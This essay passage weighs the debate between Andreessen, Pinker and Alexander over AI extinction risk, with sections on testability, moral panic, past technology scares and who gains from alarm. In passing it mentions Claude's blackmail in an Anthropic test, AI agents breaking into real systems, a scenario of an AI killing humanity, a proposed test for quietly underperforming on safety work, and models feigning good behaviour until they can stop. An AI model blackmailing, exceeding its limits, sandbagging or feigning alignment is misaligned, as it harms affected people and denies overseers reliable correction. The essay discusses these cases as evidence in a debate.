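*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), a long reply from November, begins with the grimmer ending of "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. A superintelligent AI spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it finds the remaining humans too much of an impediment and kills them with biological weapons. The story may well be far-fetched, but it doesn't commit the fallacy Pinker describes, because the AI kills people for being in the way and has no lust for domination.

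Pinker has other arguments that don't depend on motives. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical summary of the exchange, reports that Pinker counts AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over the power themselves. This dependence is a safeguard for now, but it would weaken as companies automate more factories and power stations. Alexander puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Pinker dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also notes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation. Pinker therefore agrees with Andreessen much more about motives than about policy.

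### What would count as evidence?

Andreessen asked "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how we would know that danger was near. Researchers can't run an experiment on whether AI will cause human extinction, but they can test claims that the argument for it depends on, including whether training can give a system aims its makers didn't intend, and whether the makers would notice. Andreessen told Thompson that a machine contains only what we design into it, which implies that training can't give it unintended aims. Claude's blackmail in Anthropic's test is evidence against that.

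A break-in by an AI agent could also count against Andreessen's claim. Suppose a company asks an agent to attack a simulated network, and the agent finds signs that the network is real. If it continues anyway, it is pursuing a goal past the limits its makers intended, without any malice.

This would be a small example of the first and third steps in the reply to Andreessen. It wouldn't show an AI inventing its own aims, because people would have set the task.

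AI agents have broken into real systems, and some sceptics see only ordinary security failures in this. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) discusses an OpenAI agent that breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, and concludes that the real danger is mundane and that the laboratories make it worse by fixating on a coming machine god. Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, told Lehmann (2026) in October, in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, that it was "complete and absolute nonsense" to think AI systems would come alive, realise that people were exploiting them and wipe out humanity. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He considers AI agents different, since they can act as well as talk, and his worries include cybersecurity and product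 liability.

Few of the pessimists whom Truong and colleagues studied predicted an AI uprising. They worried more about capable systems with the wrong goals. The portal breach was not an uprising, but it is relevant to that worry if the agent ignored signs that it should stop. In that case, Korman's mundane danger and the existential one could come from the same fault in systems of very different ability.

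Researchers can also look for aims that a model doesn't reveal. They could give it pairs of equally hard coding tasks, describe one task in each pair as safety research and the other as ordinary work, and compare the results. If the model did worse on the safety tasks without saying so, and nobody had trained it to do so, that result would be harder to reconcile with Andreessen's view than a break-in would be.

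Even that result wouldn't show that a model was trying to take over anything, since its training might have given it moral objections to the work. Developers could also use the experiment to check whether their usual monitoring caught the drop.

Andreessen's complaint about testability is most reasonable when models behave well. If models behaved better as they became more capable, that ought to count against MIRI's claim that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals. But a worried researcher could answer that a clever enough model would behave well until it could safely stop, and then no amount of good behaviour would count as evidence against the claim. To avoid this, researchers need ways to tell a well-behaved model from one that is pretending, and to say in advance what result would reassure them.

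Until they can do both, Andreessen's question about how we would know danger was near won't have a full answer, but that doesn't justify worrying less about AI.

We can't determine from tests of a model's aims alone whether AI could overpower humanity, because that also depends on its abilities. A model with bad aims and little ability may be harmless, and a reassuring result for one model may not hold for a much more capable successor.

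## Is fear of AI a moral panic?

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in his 1972 book *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*. He had studied how Britain reacted to fights between mods and rockers, two rival youth groups, in seaside towns in the 1960s, and he drew a typical sequence from it. People come to see some group or condition as a threat to society's values. Newspapers and broadcasters simplify and exaggerate it, and the public grows anxious. Editors, bishops and politicians condemn the people blamed, whom Cohen called "folk devils", while experts offer diagnoses and remedies. The authorities bring in new laws or heavier policing, and then the alarm fades, though the laws may stay.

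Cohen didn't claim that the problem behind a panic is imaginary, only that people exaggerate how serious or typical it is. Andreessen agrees, but he adds that a moral panic is "by its very nature irrational", and sociologists are less sure. Cohen later defended the word "panic" as an extended metaphor. *Moral panic about “covidiots” in Canadian newspaper coverage of COVID-19*, which examines how the press treated people blamed for breaking pandemic rules, describes panics as power struggles between groups with different interests rather than random outbursts.

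### The five criteria

In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned Cohen's idea into five criteria for a moral panic: concern about a group's behaviour, hostility towards the group, a fair degree of consensus that the threat is serious, disproportion between the concern and the actual harm, and volatility, meaning that the alarm flares up suddenly and dies down.

Americans are concerned about AI. In late September 2026, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent thought it too slow, according to a survey by the polling centre AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the same month, 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38 percent "very" and the rest "somewhat" concerned. Some of them may think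 the threat is unlikely, since someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred could reasonably be "somewhat concerned".

Hostility is harder to find, partly because it isn't clear who the folk devils would be. The best candidates are the people who run AI companies. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in them. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports that a few activists have gone further, throwing acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalising Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. But most distrust is milder. Goode and Ben-Yehuda also expected folk devils to look weak and disorganised, whereas AI executives are among the most powerful people in the world.

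Americans show more consensus on what the government should do about AI than on how dangerous it is. About eight in ten, with similar shares in both parties, want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29 percent of Republicans. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Andreessen accepts that bad people will do bad things with AI, so about half of Americans are more concerned about a danger he acknowledges.

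Alarm about AI does come in waves. Philip Ball, a science writer, traces the latest one in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic and posted that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Ball finds it odd that this caused such a stir, since people had been making the same claims for years. But the worry hasn't died down between waves. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. The worry may still fade, but it has lasted three years and grown, so it isn't very volatile.

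The remaining criterion is disproportion, which Goode and Ben-Yehuda considered essential. Widespread worry is not a moral panic if it is proportionate to the threat. With the mods and rockers, a researcher could compare the headlines with the number of arrests and broken windows. Nobody can make such a comparison for human extinction from AI. The public is far too worried if the chance of extinction is one in a billion, but too calm if it is more than 10 percent within a decade, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic estimated when he backed Coxon. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives.

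Calling the fear of AI a moral panic means calling it out of proportion to the risk, so anyone who uses the label must already have an estimate of the risk and can't use the label to support that estimate. Andreessen puts the risk of a machine deciding to kill us at roughly zero, because he thinks the idea is a category error. If he is right, "moral panic" describes the fear fairly well, but he has no other grounds for the label. The futurist Ross Dawson, who agrees with most of Andreessen's essay, writes in *Argument analysis of Andreessen’s ‘AI Will Save the World’ article* that talk of a moral panic is probably fair but "does not validate his broader case".

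Without estimating the overall risk from AI, critics can still check whether people exaggerate particular events. The podcaster Andrew Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, complains that safety organisations were arguably far too dramatic about a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, when very little harm followed. If he is right, those reports were disproportionate however dangerous AI is. The public's demands look fairly moderate. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Asked about pace, 47 percent wanted the companies to slow down and 30 percent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it and are optimistic about its use in science.

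### The argument from past scares

Andreessen thinks the alarm about AI is exaggerated partly because electric lighting, cars, radio and the Internet all set off panics too. He cites the Pessimists Archive, which collects old warnings about inventions people now take for granted. He reasons that if all those alarms were false, this one probably is too.

If people panic about most new technologies, a panic is only weak evidence of danger. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 5 percent of new technologies are gravely dangerous, and that people panic about all of those and about 90 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 technologies, people would panic about all 50 dangerous ones and 855 of the 950 harmless ones. Only 50 of those 905 panics would be about something dangerous, so learning of a panic would raise the estimated chance that a technology is gravely dangerous from 5 percent to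 about 5.5 percent.

A panic would be slightly reassuring if people panicked less often about dangerous technologies than about harmless ones. If they panicked about only 70 percent of the dangerous ones, and still about 90 percent of the harmless ones, the estimate would fall to 3.9 percent. For it to fall to 1 percent, they would have to overlook about five in every six dangerous technologies while panicking about nearly all the harmless ones. Unless people misjudge danger that badly, panic is weak evidence either way.

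In this example, nearly all the reassurance comes from the assumption that only 5 percent of technologies are dangerous. Andreessen's best historical argument is therefore that few technologies have turned out to be disasters, and that argument would be just as strong if nobody had ever panicked about them.

We can't work out what share of alarms are false from the Pessimists Archive, though, because it is a collection of false alarms. In his notes on Andreessen's essay, Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever *correctly* predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. One person who did was the physician Alice Hamilton, who warned in 1925 against putting lead in petrol. Oil companies went on doing it for decades, and it poisoned children all over the world.

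Some of the alarms are also hard to classify as true or false. Cars kill more than a million people a year, and would kill more without speed limits and seat belts, which exist because people worried about cars. Andreessen links to the archive's article on Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, as evidence that the present panic about AI isn't the first. In 1960 Wiener warned that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. This is the worry about misalignment, and counting it as a false alarm assumes that Andreessen is right.

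Many scares about new media had little in common with the fear of AI. Walsh (2020), in *Social media and moral panics*, mentions penny dreadfuls, pinball and comic books, which adults thought would corrupt the young. Even if those fears were wrong, people could still be right to fear a machine that can outthink them.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias answered Andreessen's *Manifesto* in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He uses the term "Techno-Optimist's Fallacy" for the leap from the true observation that technology has on the whole made human life far better to the conclusion that every new technology is good. His counterexamples include fentanyl, cigarettes and nuclear weapons. He adds that most technologies are usable only because we have safeguards for them. One of his readers replied that techno-optimists don't think all progress is good, and merely distrust activists and officials to decide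 which progress to allow. That position is more sensible, but someone could hold it and still think AI is very dangerous.

Scott Alexander criticized the argument from past scares in a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to a thread that argued that people once feared coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. He calls this the "coffeepocalypse" argument, and compares it to saying that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must be a kind of fish. He also considers the coffee example weak, because kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution and, he says, the coffee houses did breed it.

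Alexander considers a better version of the argument, in which the story about coffee might be meant to remind us of many other false alarms. But people have also ignored real dangers, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and global warming. He says the reminder is useful only if panics are more common than ignored dangers, which nobody has shown. We really need to know how often people panic about dangerous technologies compared with harmless ones, and nobody seems to have counted that either. He admits that his own side does something similar. Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. This shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it isn't evidence about AI in particular.

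Andreessen's defenders can still make a more modest claim, that so many false alarms should raise the standard of proof for the next one. This is reasonable, and a frightening story won't meet that standard. Someone who starts with a 5 percent belief that AI is gravely dangerous needs evidence that is 19 times more likely to appear if it is than if it isn't, just to reach even odds. For someone who starts at 1 percent, the evidence must be 99 times more likely.

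A forecaster's own record is a better guide than the record of humanity as a whole. Sharp uses this kind of evidence against Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sharp recalls that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a weak language model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. He also mentions Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs. GPT-2 is a fair example of a false alarm, but it is too early to call the jobs forecast one, because Amodei allowed up to five years for it.

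But we may need less evidence to take precautions against a danger than to believe in it. Airlines ground aircraft for faults that probably wouldn't cause a crash. A record of false warnings is also less reassuring about extinction than about other dangers. Nobody would be left to examine a warning of extinction that came true, so every past warning we can examine will have been false, however large the risk was.

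### Who gains from the alarm?

Many people dismiss the fear of extinction by asking who benefits from it, as Andreessen does with his Baptists and Bootleggers. He also compares believers in AI risk to an apocalyptic cult, and writes that they have no secret knowledge and have "whipped themselves into a frenzy". This is hard to reconcile with the charge of moral panic, because a cult is a small group with strange beliefs and a moral panic needs wide agreement. Andreessen could reply that the cult started the alarm and newspapers spread it. But the definition of millenarianism he quotes, belief in a coming transformation of society that will change everything, also fits people who, like him, expect AI to help us cure all diseases and travel to the stars. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, yet he objects that shouting "you're in a cult" doesn't answer whether it will.

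Critics of the industry blame AI companies for the fear. Ball argues that the industry has imposed the story of extinction on the public, drawing on a long history of tales about intelligent machines. In his view, it has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are dangerous because they are works of genius. Paris Marx, who writes the newsletter Disconnect, made a related complaint about the hopeful story in a reply to Andreessen's essay, saying that the technology industry uses "misleading futuristic visions" to create hype and make huge profits.

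Luccioni and LaCroix develop this into a theory of an inverted moral panic. In Cohen's model, respectable people raise the alarm about a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that with AI, the leaders of the top laboratories and their investors raise the alarm about their own product, and the folk devil is an imaginary, hugely capable version of commercial software. They think this works as advertising, since a company that says its product could destroy civilisation is also calling it powerful. They add that the alarm distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as straining electricity and water supplies, and that it can justify licensing rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

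Luccioni and LaCroix's point about licensing is almost exactly Andreessen's argument about Bootleggers, yet their politics are nearly the opposite of his. They want democratic control over the industry's expansion and legal accountability for AI companies, while he wants companies to build as fast as they can. Their agreement is striking, but none of them reaches the conclusion by estimating the risk. Luccioni and LaCroix define a moral panic as outrage far beyond the objective harm, but they assume the disproportion, much as Andreessen does, and treat superintelligence as speculation that may never come to anything.

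If the alarm is advertising, it has worked badly on the public, since only 24 percent of Americans have even some trust in the leaders of AI companies. It may work better on investors. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that those leaders are also calling for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. That would be an odd sales strategy, unless they expect the rules to hurt their competitors more.

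The AI industry may have spread the fear of AI, but it can't have invented it, because people with no AI company to promote expressed the same fear decades ago. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Wiener gave his warning nine years later.

Motives are harder to judge in more recent cases. Hinton and Coxon both sacrificed something by resigning, but both also got a lot of attention. Andreessen would say that Hinton is confessing guilt to claim credit. That could be true of anyone who regrets important work, so it doesn't help us tell vanity from sincerity. Andreessen's evidence about money is also thin. One of his links for the claim that people are "paid to attack AI" leads to a Stanford report. Jacobs followed the link and learned that the researchers had found many benefits as well as some causes for concern.

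Andreessen does badly on the same test, because he profits if people believe that AI is safe. As Disconnect points out, his essay could raise the value of AI companies in the short term whether or not they deliver what they promise. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains that venture capitalists need grand stories about the future because they buy stakes in companies that don't yet make a profit, and have to persuade others that the technology will create new industries. The paper adds that they can use existential risk in the same way, by presenting a risky bet as a duty to future generations.

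Andreessen's investments are a reason to give his word less weight where he offers no argument, as when he asserts that a machine can't have goals because it isn't alive. They don't make him wrong, any more than a salary makes a safety researcher wrong.
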